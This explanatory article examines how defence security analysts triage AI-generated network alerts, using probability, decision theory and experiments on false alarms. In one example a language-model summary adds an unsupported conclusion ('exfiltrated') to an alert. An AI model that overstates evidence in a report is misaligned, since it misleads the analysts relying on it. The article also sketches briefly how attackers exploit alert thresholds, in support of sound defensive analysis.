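# How Defence Cybersecurity Analysts Interpret AI-Generated Security Alerts, and How Alert Design Affects Their Decisions

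## What a machine-generated security alert is and who reads it

Armed forces and national governments employ analysts to watch their computer networks for intruders. Nobody can read the full record of what happens on a large network, so these analysts mostly work from alerts, which are machine-generated notices that some activity may be an attack. The team that handles alerts, and the place where it works, is called a security operations centre (SOC). Someone there first decides whether to close, investigate or escalate each alert, a step known as triage, after the medical term.

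Machine-learning models now do part of the work before that decision by flagging unusual behaviour, scoring it, ordering the queue and writing summaries. An AI-generated alert is one whose detection, score, ranking or wording comes from such a model. Few researchers have tested serving defence analysts on these alerts, so conclusions about defence rely heavily on studies of civilian analysts, students and simulated tasks.

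The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs and protects networks that the whole Pentagon shares. Analysts in its monitoring service defend more than 2.4 million users and nearly 600 partner organisations, according to *Disciplined analysis drives comprehensive cyber defense* (Gunn, 2025).

### One alert, from log to queue

In an invented example, someone uses a supply sergeant's account and the correct password to log in at 02:14 to a server that schedules fuel and spare parts for a brigade. The server writes one line to its log, giving the time, the account, the source network address and the word "success". It writes thousands of similar lines that night.

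A small program on the server copies the line to a central log system, usually called a SIEM (security information and event management). A network sensor at the edge of the base separately records the same connection as two addresses, a duration and a volume of data. The central system converts both records to a common format, links them, and runs detection logic on the combined data. At DISA, analysts write some of that logic to supplement what vendors provide. Gunn calls each piece an "analytic" and lists what it can draw on: network traffic, logs from servers and user machines, earlier alerts and intelligence. The team is moving to a scheme of up to 24 descriptive fields per analytic, covering the threat it should catch, so that defenders at other sites can find and reuse it. Without that description, an analyst may know that something matched but not what the analytic's author was looking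 for.

One analytic matches the sergeant's login. The central system creates an alert and puts it in a queue, where an analyst on the night shift opens it some minutes later.

| Field | In the invented alert | How to read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | High | How much harm this kind of attack could do. The author of the detection often sets it in advance. |
| Score | 87 out of 100 | How far the login departs from the account's past behaviour. |
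| Reason | First login from this workstation; outside usual hours | The features that did most to raise the score. |
| Affected asset | Logistics server, fuel and spares | What is at stake, provided the list of assets is up to date. |
| Related events | Two failed logins six minutes earlier; a 40-megabyte download afterwards | Activity that the system has linked by account, machine or time. |

An alert's score, which measures how unusual an event is, is easy to confuse with its severity, which is how much harm the event could do. A very unusual login can be nearly harmless, and one that looks ordinary can be very damaging if it was made by a foreign intelligence officer. A score of 87 out of 100 also doesn't mean an 87% chance of attack, unless someone has compared past scores with what happened.

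The sergeant moved to another base on Monday for an exercise and is working nights there. That fact would settle the matter, but none of the five fields includes it. It is in a personnel system that the SOC cannot search, so the analyst has to phone someone.

### Rules, learned models and language models

A fixed rule could have produced this alert. Somebody would have written it to raise an alert whenever a person logs in to a logistics server between 20:00 and 06:00 from a machine that is not on the approved list. The analyst can read the rule, confirm that it matched, and complain to its author. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes early SOCs as working largely this way, with systems that looked for known malware signatures, keywords and patterns such as repeated password guessing. These rules worked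 poorly against attacks that nobody had seen before, and they produced many false positives.

A learned model could also have produced the alert. An anomaly model learns what is normal for the account and flags departures from it. A classification model sorts new activity using past examples that people have labelled malicious or harmless. Either can be part of an intrusion detection system (IDS), which is software that watches network or computer activity and raises alerts. The weakness of anomaly detection is that being unusual is not the same as being hostile, and Mohsin and colleagues blame early statistical versions for adding to analysts' workload by failing to separate the two. With a learned model, the alert's reason field gives an estimate of which features weighed most, not a written instruction that the analyst can look up.

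Language models usually work on alerts that other software has already raised. One might add this summary to the alert about the sergeant's login: "Probable credential theft. Account exfiltrated 40 MB from logistics server. Recommend escalation." The log records only a download, but "exfiltrated" means that somebody stole the data. An analyst in a hurry may not notice that the model added this conclusion.

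Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, divide the work that AI does on existing alerts into four stages. Filtering removes alerts that are probably harmless before an analyst sees them. Prioritisation ranks the rest. Correlation groups alerts that seem to belong to one attack. In the fourth stage, language models help the analyst interpret the result. An alert from a fixed rule therefore becomes an AI-generated alert once a model has ranked or reworded it. Filtering deserves the most suspicion, because analysts can question a bad score or summary but not an alert they never see. Only a small subset of the survey's 87 core studies ran tests in a working security operations centre or on live data from one. Many of the rest used public benchmark data or simulations.

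### Tiers and the three decisions

SOCs commonly sort analysts into tiers. In the scheme that Ndichu and colleagues use, Tier 1 does the initial triage, Tier 2 investigates incidents and escalates them further, and Tier 3 does forensics and hunts for intruders who have not set off an alert. Job titles vary widely between centres, and in a small centre one person may do all of this in a single shift.

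The night analyst is Tier 1, and she can close the alert, investigate it or escalate it. To close it, she only has to record a reason, but if she is wrong, the intruder stays and the next login of the same kind will look familiar. To investigate, she pulls the workstation's logs and rings the duty officer at the other base while the rest of the queue waits. To escalate, she hands the case to Tier 2 with her reasons. This takes up the time of Tier 2 analysts, who are scarcer, and may end with someone locking the account or disconnecting the server.

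Analysts never get to some alerts. Ndichu and colleagues define the "uninvestigated rate" as the fraction of alerts on which no analyst makes any decision. When an intruder triggers an alert, leaving it uninvestigated helps the intruder as much as closing it would.

### False alarms and benign triggers

SOC staff often use "false positive" for two different kinds of alert. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, including five at a UK defence organisation's own SOC, about the security tools they were using. The analysts distinguished false alarms, where no security-relevant event took place, from benign triggers, where the alert correctly matches its rule but concerns activity that the organisation accepts. An example of a benign trigger is an alert about a vulnerable version of Java that the organisation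 keeps because an old system depends on it.

The sergeant's login is a benign trigger if the fixed rule caught it, because the sergeant really did log in at night from an unapproved machine, but for a legitimate reason. The alert would have been a false alarm if the server's clock had been eight hours wrong and the sergeant had logged in at mid-morning from the usual desk.

Suppose a centre handles 1,000 alerts in a week, of which 10 are real attacks, and reports "99% false positives". Of the other 990, 190 are false alarms and 800 are benign triggers. The detection software was wrong in 19% of all alerts, a figure called the false-alarm share. A buyer who compared products on the 99% figure would blame the software for 800 alerts in which it applied its rules correctly. Interviewees in the Oxford study attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

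False alarms and benign triggers also need different fixes. Someone has to correct the signature, the model or the clock after a false alarm, whereas a benign trigger needs an exception for the exercise or the old Java machine. Exceptions are risky because one written for the exercise also covers an attacker who steals the sergeant's password while it is running. A filtering model can create a similar risk without any exception if a centre trains it on closed tickets that record 800 accepted activities only as "false positive". The model then learns to suppress a pattern that was harmless only because of who was behind it.

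AI-generated alerts make it harder to distinguish a benign trigger from a false positive. The definition of a benign trigger depends on a rule that the activity either matched or did not, and an anomaly model has no such rule. If the model flags a login that was unusual but innocent, an analyst could defend either label.

The term "false-positive rate" is also ambiguous. In statistics, it means the fraction of harmless events that trigger an alert. If the centre's sensors recorded 10 million harmless events that week, 990 unwanted alerts would be about 0.01% of them, so a detector with a very low false-positive rate can still fill a queue entirely with unwanted alerts. Ndichu and colleagues use the term for a third quantity, the fraction of benign alerts that the analyst wrongly calls malicious. They also label every alert either malicious or benign, which omits the distinction that the interviewed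 analysts drew.

### What is different about defence

Military SOCs buy many of the same products as banks but face a different mix of attackers. In April 2026 the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said hostile states had learned that it works better to "quietly hollow us out" than to confront Britain directly. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* also reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's civilian cyber defence agency, had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, double the number the year before. Most were attacks by hostile states. Criminals who encrypt files for ransom eventually reveal themselves, but a spy with a working password may trigger only a few low-scoring alerts, the kind a busy analyst closes first. This is partly why DISA's teams hunt for undetected intruders.

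Acting on an alert can also do damage. Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, reports a November 2026 speech by Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads both DISA and the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command. Stanton asked the audience to imagine automating a configuration change on their own networks, and then to think through the second- and third-order effects in a warfighting domain. Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *The Human Firewall* (2025), a Ministry of Defence blog post about the monitoring centre at Corsham, includes a smaller example from a British corporal. Security sensors there were blocking upgrades that a critical platform needed before it could deploy, and he had little time to write a new rule that let them through and kept the protection in place.

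Defence networks are divided by classification and by command. Stanton, who is responsible for defending SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information, said he would not let a corps commander's "dirty data" enter it unchecked. Under the design he described, the commander may accept risks inside his own area, but data leaving that area must pass through a security appliance. For an analyst, these divisions probably mean that part of a suspicious login's history can be on a network she can't access. They also limit her authority. Even if she is certain that the logistics server is compromised, someone responsible for fuel deliveries decides whether to disconnect it.

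Analysts then move to other roles. The Corsham corporal arrived in 2018, spent two and a half years as an analyst on shift, and now writes and updates detection rules. One career described in an official blog is weak evidence about a workforce, though the same blog post describes a restructured career path, open to anyone in defence with two years in a cyber role, which has drawn more than 150 people. Where postings are short, a centre keeps losing the knowledge of local habits that analysts need to recognise a benign trigger.

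### AI in defence monitoring centres, 2025–2026

The US Army has said the most about putting AI into its analysts' work. Its main platform for defensive cyber data, Gabriel Nimbus, now has a workflow engine called NimbusAI and a conversational interface called GuardianGPT, which lets soldiers query the data in ordinary language. Captain Ryan Brown, who leads integration, said in *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) that soldiers would stop digging through data for a threat and start "assessing an already-identified threat". This is an Army press story and gives no error rates, but the wording matters because an analyst who opens a case labelled as an identified threat starts from the conclusion that triage is meant to test.

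In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. By October the task force had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. It trains them in an isolated test environment and then lets them work on the Army's own network. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said none had yet strayed, in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). He also said that all the agents' work currently has a human in the loop and that each machine team checks in with its human team daily, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). These statements leave unclear whether a person approves each alert closure or reviews closures once a day. A mistake loses minutes under the first arrangement,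 but an intruder may gain most of a day under the second.

DISA officials want more automation but acknowledge obstacles to it. In June 2026 Brian Hermann, who heads the agency's cyber acquisition, said he had always favoured automating 75% to 80% of a defensive operator's daily work. MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine* also reports his view that the Pentagon is not ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale, because nobody yet knows how to accredit those decisions or rule out that an adversary has poisoned the system. Under his plan, humans would first approve the response rules that AI proposes and later let some take effect immediately. MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats* reports that on 2 December his colleague Alex Hornberger described the old approach as "more people to look at logs"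 and said it could not keep up. Vincent's (2026) *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* reports that the Pentagon has made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff.

The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* reported in November that NATO's communications agency has access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models for reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a month, according to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). That is heavy use, but the figure does not separate alert work from code review, which can use very large amounts of text. Participants in NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise also built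 and tested agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge.

Britain's largest programme is still only a plan. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)'s *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that the intelligence agency GCHQ, the NCSC's parent, expects it to be running within five years and to use agents to identify threats to energy, water, health care, transport and finance.

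The NCSC's current advice to SOCs is in *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), which the NCSC wrote with its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and Australia. The fuller text from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists overreliance on AI and "oversight fatigue" among the risks, and calls for human approval of any high-impact action. It also describes an example SOC where an AI platform triages alerts and staff gradually come to trust it to suppress false positives. The agencies ask organisations to keep monitoring their AI's performance, but nobody in the example checks a sample of the alerts the platform suppressed.

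## What theory says an analyst should do with an alert

An analyst who opens an alert can use probability theory to estimate how likely it is to be a real attack, and decision theory to judge whether that likelihood is high enough to justify acting. Both need numbers that few centres have measured, such as how common attacks are and how much harm a missed attack does. Even with guessed numbers, the calculations show which quantities matter most.

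### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alerts

Suppose a network's sensors record 1,000,000 events in a day, of which 20 belong to attacks. A detector with 99% sensitivity flags nearly all 20. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless events. The analysts therefore face about 1,020 alerts, and only 1.9% of them are real.

People who hear that a detector is 99% accurate tend to expect most of its alerts to be real. Their mistake is to ignore the base rate, which here is 20 in a million. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the detector's two error rates:

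P(attack, given an alert) = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

= (0.00002 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00002 × 0.99 + 0.99998 × 0.001) = 0.019

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) has as its main result that the share of alerts that are real depends far more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity. Axelsson imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a million log records a day, and two intrusions that each left traces in ten records. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alerts would be real, even at 100% sensitivity. Cutting that rate to 0.001% would raise the share to about 66%. At this lower rate, 58% of alerts would be real even if the detector missed 30% of attacks.

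Axelsson had less evidence for his view of how many false alerts people will tolerate. He assumed that a security officer could cope if half of all alerts were false, but suspected that even this was too optimistic. No one had yet run experiments on the question in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships. He acknowledged that his base rate was also an assumption. Ndichu and colleagues still list the problem he described as a primary driver of alert fatigue.

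An analyst can do the same calculation in odds, which makes it easier to add evidence. Before the alert, the odds of an attack are 1 to 50,000. The detector is 990 times as likely to flag an attack event as a harmless one (99% against 0.1%), so the alert raises the odds to about 1 to 50. Suppose a large download straight after login is 20 times as common in account thefts as in ordinary night work. If the analyst finds one, the odds rise to about 2 to 5, or a probability of 28%.

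That last multiplication is valid only if the download is new information. If the model had already used it to produce the score, the analyst would be counting it twice. A language model's summary of the same log, such as "probable credential theft", may help the analyst understand the case faster, but it adds no evidence and should not change the odds, however confidently it is worded. A phone call to the supply sergeant's new base does count as new evidence, because it gives the analyst information the detector never had.

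### When to escalate

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Let C_FP be the cost of a needless investigation, and C_FN the extra damage from missing an attack rather than catching it. If the analyst escalates, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × C_FP. If she closes the alert, it is p × C_FN. She should escalate when closing would cost at least as much as escalating:

p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

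which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack is 10 times as harmful as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, and the analyst should close the 1.9% alert. If it is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/101, or 1.0%, and she should escalate the same alert. The choice changes from closing to escalating at a ratio of about 50 to 1. Two centres can therefore treat identical alerts in opposite ways without either making an error, because a missed attack may do more harm at one than at the other.

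Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply this rule to SOC alerts with a cost ratio of 10 to 1, and also test ratios from 5 to 1 to 20 to 1. An analyst following the rule would close the 1.9% alert at all of these ratios, which are illustrative, not measured. In defence the true ratio could be much higher, since a foreign intelligence service that goes unnoticed may stay for months. But C_FP can also be high. If escalation often leads someone to disconnect a server that schedules fuel deliveries, a false positive does much more harm than wasting an hour of a colleague's time.

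The threshold should also vary by asset, because C_FN does. A 3% chance of an intruder may justify escalation on a logistics server but not on a lobby printer. The value of p has to be a real probability, not a raw score like the 87 on the sergeant's alert.

The analyst can also investigate before she closes or escalates an alert. Suppose a needless escalation wastes one hour, and a phone call would show for certain whether the alert is genuine. If wrongly closing the alert is 10 times as bad as needlessly escalating it, she would close it without the call, with an expected loss of 0.19 hours, so the call is worth making if it takes less than about 12 minutes. If wrongly closing it is 100 times as bad, she would escalate it without the call, with an expected loss of 0.98 hours, so the call is worth making even if it takes almost an hour. Investigation is most valuable when closing and escalating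 look about equally bad.

### When there isn't enough time

The escalation rule treats each alert as if it were the only one. At ten minutes each, the centre's 1,020 daily alerts would take 170 hours to investigate. Five analysts on each of three eight-hour shifts provide 120 hours, which leaves about 300 alerts uninvestigated. If analysts worked through the queue in order of arrival, it would be a matter of chance which 300 they missed.

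A better policy is to rank alerts by the loss that a minute of work is expected to prevent, and to go down the list until time runs out. This amounts to adding a charge for the analyst's time. If an alert takes t minutes and the best alternative use of each minute is worth λ, the threshold becomes:

p ≥ (C_FP + λt) ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

On a quiet night, λ is zero and the original rule applies. Suppose that on a busy night the work the analyst has to put aside is worth as much as one needless investigation. At a cost ratio of 100 to 1, the threshold then doubles from 1.0% to 2.0%, so she should close a 1.9% alert that she should escalate on a quiet night. Closing it is the correct decision for her, but the organisation is accepting a risk that it would have paid for more staff to avoid.

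Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, build a similar limit into a model of three detection layers followed by a human reviewer. They conclude that having people review every alert is not the best way to catch attacks. In their simulation, raising the share of alerts reviewed from 12% to 100% cut the fraction of harmless events that led to action from 12.6% to 0.7%. But it also cut the fraction of attacks caught from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the simulated analyst wrongly dismissed one attack in ten.

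Aljumaily and colleagues openly assume that the system acts on every alert nobody reviews and that the action always works. Their conclusion depends on this assumption. On a network with a million harmless events a day, acting on 12.6% of them would mean 126,000 unjustified interventions daily. No commander would accept that if the intervention was locking an account or isolating a server. The simulation also picks alerts for review at random, whereas a real centre would start with the riskiest. It still shows that the calculation should include analysts' error rate, and that human review has drawbacks as well as benefits.

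An analyst's available attention also varies with circumstances. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a concept in which a submarine's fire control technician watches a cybersecurity display for nearly a thousand networked devices on top of weapons and tracking duties. The paper proposes estimating the technician's workload from data the boat already records, such as depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often the boat manoeuvres. High workload would raise the threshold for low-value alerts. Open communications links would lower it, because they make it more likely that an outsider can get in.

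The technician would see only the most serious alerts while the submarine is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection. During a routine communications window, she would see many more and could pass a doubtful one to a cyber team ashore. Nobody has tested the proposal, and Conklin and colleagues describe its central claim as a hypothesis that such data can predict how well a person reviews alerts.

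### Skill and willingness to say "attack"

An analyst who misses many attacks may be bad at recognising them or may be reluctant to escalate. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each event gives the observer some strength of evidence. Attacks produce stronger evidence on average than harmless events, but the two ranges overlap. The observer's ability to tell them apart, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The observer also has a cutoff and says "attack" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Many papers call d′ "sensitivity", but it is not the fraction of attacks caught, which also depends on the cutoff.

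An analyst who escalates 69% of attacks and 31% of harmless events and one who escalates 31% of attacks and 7% of harmless events both have a d′ of 1. They are equally good at telling attacks from harmless events and differ only in where they set the cutoff for escalating. A manager who counted only missed attacks would send the second analyst for retraining. Training in attack techniques or better log data could raise d′. New instructions about what is worth escalating, or a manager who stops complaining about false escalations, would move the cutoff without changing d′.

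The best cutoff follows from the same costs and base rate as the escalation rule. The observer should say "attack" when the evidence is at least this many times as likely under an attack as under harmless activity:

((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × (C_FP ÷ C_FN)

If the base rate of attacks is 20 in a million and missing an attack is 10 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, an analyst should act only when the evidence is at least 5,000 times as likely under an attack as without one. An alert that is 990 times as likely doesn't meet that threshold. If missing an attack is 100 times as bad, the threshold drops to 500 and the same alert justifies acting.

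*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) shows that an analyst should need less evidence of her own to call an event an attack when the detector raises an alert than when it doesn't. The gap between these two thresholds should depend only on how well the detector distinguishes attacks from harmless activity. If the detector is uninformative, there should be no gap, and if it is perfect, she should follow it regardless of her own evidence.

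Their calculations also show that a second opinion may add little. If analyst and machine both have a d′ of 1 and combine their information perfectly, they reach about 1.3. If the machine has a d′ of 2, they reach only 2.06. Even these gains depend on the two making independent errors. An analyst and a detector that use the same logs will often be wrong about the same events, so an analyst adds most when she has information the machine lacks.

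People generally move their cutoffs too little. They give good aids too little weight, though they give useless ones too much. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 Tel Aviv University students sort rectangles by length into "intact" and "defective" with advice from a simulated classifier. When students with a d′ of 1 had an aid with a d′ of 2.3, their two cutoffs were about half as far apart as they should have been. Their combined d′ with the aid was 2.0, so they would have done better by copying the aid.

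That finding gives reason not to assume that a human check always improves a machine's decisions, but it doesn't transfer directly to a SOC. In the experiment, 40% of the items were defective, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Real attacks are thousands of times rarer than that, and an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out.

### Compliance, reliance and trust

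Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. A compliant analyst opens a new alert promptly and works on it, while a reliant analyst who sees an empty queue turns to other work without searching the logs for anything the detector missed.

Different faults should damage compliance and reliance. Frequent false alarms give an analyst reason to comply less, while discovering an intruder that the detector missed gives her reason to rely on it less. In practice, the two effects may not be fully separate. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that driving-simulator studies disagree about how much false alarms reduce compliance.

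Reliance is the harder of the two to judge from experience. In the million-event example, only about one in five million events that raise no alert is an attack, so an analyst who relies on silence is right almost every time. That would still be true if the detector's sensitivity fell from 99% to 50% and it missed ten of the day's 20 attack events. An AI filter that suppresses alerts makes a centre rely more on silence.

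Trust is an attitude that influences behaviours such as compliance and reliance without fully determining them. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An analyst may ignore a tool she trusts because she has no time to open it, or follow one she distrusts because her manager insists. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues for studying compliance and reliance directly, since either can have several psychological causes. Surveys in which analysts say they trust their AI tools are therefore weak evidence of how they use them.

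Lee and See consider trust appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads people to use automation where they shouldn't, and distrust leads them to reject help they need. An analyst's trust should match the system's ability at each function, not just on average, because a model that is excellent at spotting password guessing may be poor at spotting a dishonest insider. Trust should also change over time. A model that learned a brigade's normal logins in barracks deserves less trust in the week the brigade deploys, when almost every login is unusual.

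Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. An analyst who checks the logs and reaches the same view as the machine isn't showing automation bias. With older systems, which only raised alarms, the bias mostly led people to act on false ones. When an AI tool labels alerts as harmless, the same habit will lead analysts to close alerts about real attacks that the tool has mislabelled.

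A related failure is complacency, or not monitoring a system closely enough because it usually works. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Analysts face this on most night shifts, and it undermines the idea that a human in the loop will catch the machine's errors when the centre is busiest.

### Four problems under the name of alert fatigue

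"Alert fatigue" can describe an analyst who has too many alerts, has stopped believing them, has lost focus, or is exhausted by the job. Ndichu and colleagues define it by its results, as a state in which the share of uninvestigated alerts, the false-positive rate or the loss of decision quality exceeds a site's tolerance. This definition is useful for monitoring a centre, but it doesn't identify the cause, and different causes need different remedies.

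| Problem | What it predicts | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overload: more alerts than the analyst has time or working memory for | Errors rise with the length of the queue, affect all kinds of alert, and fall when the queue shortens | Fewer or grouped alerts, better ranking, more staff |
| Learned disbelief: experience that a type of alert is nearly always wrong | Neglect of that type in particular, even on quiet shifts | Repairing or retiring the detection; showing how often it has been right |
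| Loss of vigilance: attention declines during a long watch for rare events | More misses as the hours pass, even with few alerts | Shorter watches, changes of task, test alerts |
| Burnout: lasting exhaustion and detachment from the job | Decline over weeks or months across all tasks, which one quiet shift does not cure; resignations | Changes to shifts, workload, and how much say analysts have over their work |

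The best direct attempt to separate two of these causes comes from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared overload with desensitisation, a gradual loss of response to the same alert, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software reminded them about matters such as vaccinations. They were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

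These results favour overload over desensitisation, but they don't rule out learned disbelief. Ancker and colleagues counted repeats as a source of overload because someone has to read and dismiss them. A clinician who has rejected the same reminder three times may also have reasonably decided that it is useless. The study measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they were right to, and the reminders came from fixed criteria such as age and diagnosis. For a SOC, the study is mainly a reason to test whether suppressing repeats helps before buying a new detection model.

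Learned disbelief is often rational. If one alert type has been real once in 10,000 cases, an analyst following the escalation rule should close it unless missing an attack would be about 10,000 times as bad as investigating needlessly. Designers contribute to the problem when they set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* blames this practice for the large number of false alarms in most safety-related work. On the submarine that Conklin and colleagues describe, some alerts result from how the system was installed and never clear, whatever the crew does. A sailor is right to ignore these alerts, but may start to ignore the rest of the display as well.

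People who don't believe alerts can feel less tired by them. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reports that one interviewee said staff didn't rely on the alerts in their records system, so there was "no fatigue involved". A security centre that measured alert fatigue only by asking analysts how tired they felt would count such a result as a success, even though the analysts weren't relying on the alerts.

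Loss of vigilance needs particular care because the usual remedy for overload, fewer alerts, could make it worse. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* summarises research showing that people get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. An AI filter that cuts a queue from 1,000 alerts to ten may relieve an overloaded analyst but leave a colleague on the night shift with almost nothing to do for hours.

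Signal detection theory offers one way to distinguish distrust of alerts from overload and loss of vigilance. An analyst who has stopped believing alerts raises her cutoff for escalation, so she escalates fewer attacks and fewer harmless events. Overload and loss of vigilance should reduce d′, the measure of how well she separates attacks from harmless events, so that she misses more attacks without getting better at dismissing harmless events. A centre could check for these patterns by mixing alerts with known answers into the queue and comparing results by alert type, hour of the shift and queue length. The causes can occur together, since an analyst with no time to check alerts may resort to assuming they are all false.

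### Attackers change the odds

These calculations assume a fixed base rate, but intruders can change what they do after learning how defenders behave. If analysts routinely close alerts about first logins from new workstations, then logging in from a new workstation becomes a good way to use a stolen password. These alerts become more likely to be real because analysts have stopped investigating them. The analysts' records won't show the change, since they will have marked the intruder's alerts as harmless along with the rest.

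An attacker can also create false alarms. Suppose they trigger 1,000 false alerts that look like ordinary ones. The share of alerts that come from the original attacks falls from 1.9% to 0.98%, just below the escalation threshold at a cost ratio of 100 to 1. The extra alerts also take up staff time. An attentive analyst would treat the sudden surge as evidence, but one who judged each alert separately against the threshold would close them all.

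People worried about attackers exploiting alarm systems long before machine learning. Axelsson cites a 1948 source advising burglars to tackle an alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. He also warns that an attacker could gradually train an anomaly detector to treat hostile activity as normal. Conklin and colleagues leave some display and alert activity out of their workload estimate because an adversary might influence it, but they include alert volume when estimating how much the sailor can review. An attacker who could flood the display with alerts might therefore raise the alert threshold and hide the real intrusion.

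Fixed thresholds are risky for this reason, and Aljumaily and colleagues name them as a limitation of their model. Centres can re-estimate their base rates often, and raise them when intelligence reports or a political crisis give them reason to. They can also make their behaviour harder to predict by investigating a random sample of the alerts they would normally close or suppress. If a centre investigates 5% of these alerts and an intruder sets off 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that an analyst will investigate at least one.

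## Experiments on false alarms, rare attacks and long watches

Researchers have tested parts of this theory by giving people simulated alerts or emails and varying how many were real attacks. Most participants were students or other volunteers, and most sessions lasted an hour or less. The researchers built the alerts themselves, so the results concern how people sort real alerts from false ones, not how they react to a machine-learning model.

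### Half false alarms or 86%

The experiment closest to SOC triage was run at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had 52 people, mostly students, play junior analysts. Each participant judged 50 "impossible travel" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant cities too quickly for anyone to have travelled between them. They chose whether to escalate each alert or answered "I don't know".

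In one real alert, an account logged in from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart, through ordinary internet providers both times, with no sign of a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be somewhere else. In one false alarm, the logins came from Miami and London 0.9 hours apart, but the Miami login came through a mobile network, and a phone taken abroad may still connect through its home country. A "Security Playbook" explained such cases, rated how much concern each city deserved and listed typical travel times. Participants practised on five alerts with explanations or answers available, then worked without feedback.

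In one group, 25 of the 50 alerts were real. In the other, 7 were real, so 86% were false alarms. Participants did not know which mix they had. The analysis covers 51 people, after excluding one who failed an attention check.

| Measure | 50% false alarms (25 people) | 86% false alarms (26 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.69 |
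| Mean share of alerts judged correctly | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Median time for the task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Mean confidence, out of 5 | 3.84 | 3.84 |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not. The two groups judged almost the same share of alerts correctly, though Layman and Roden conclude that a detector with only 50% false alarms "would yield significant improvements in analyst accuracy".

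### How much of the fall in precision is arithmetic

An analyst's precision falls when a smaller share of alerts are real, even if she judges them the same way, because there are more false alarms for her to escalate by mistake.

The published averages make it possible to estimate how large this effect was. The 50% group judged 75% of alerts correctly, or 37.5 out of 50. They escalated 78% of the 25 attacks, which accounts for 19.5 correct answers. The other 18 must have been false alarms that they correctly declined to escalate, so they wrongly escalated 7 out of 25, or 28%. If people with exactly those habits had worked through the other group's queue of 7 attacks and 43 false alarms, their precision would have been:

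(0.78 × 7) ÷ (0.78 × 7 + 0.28 × 43) = 5.5 ÷ 17.5 = 0.31

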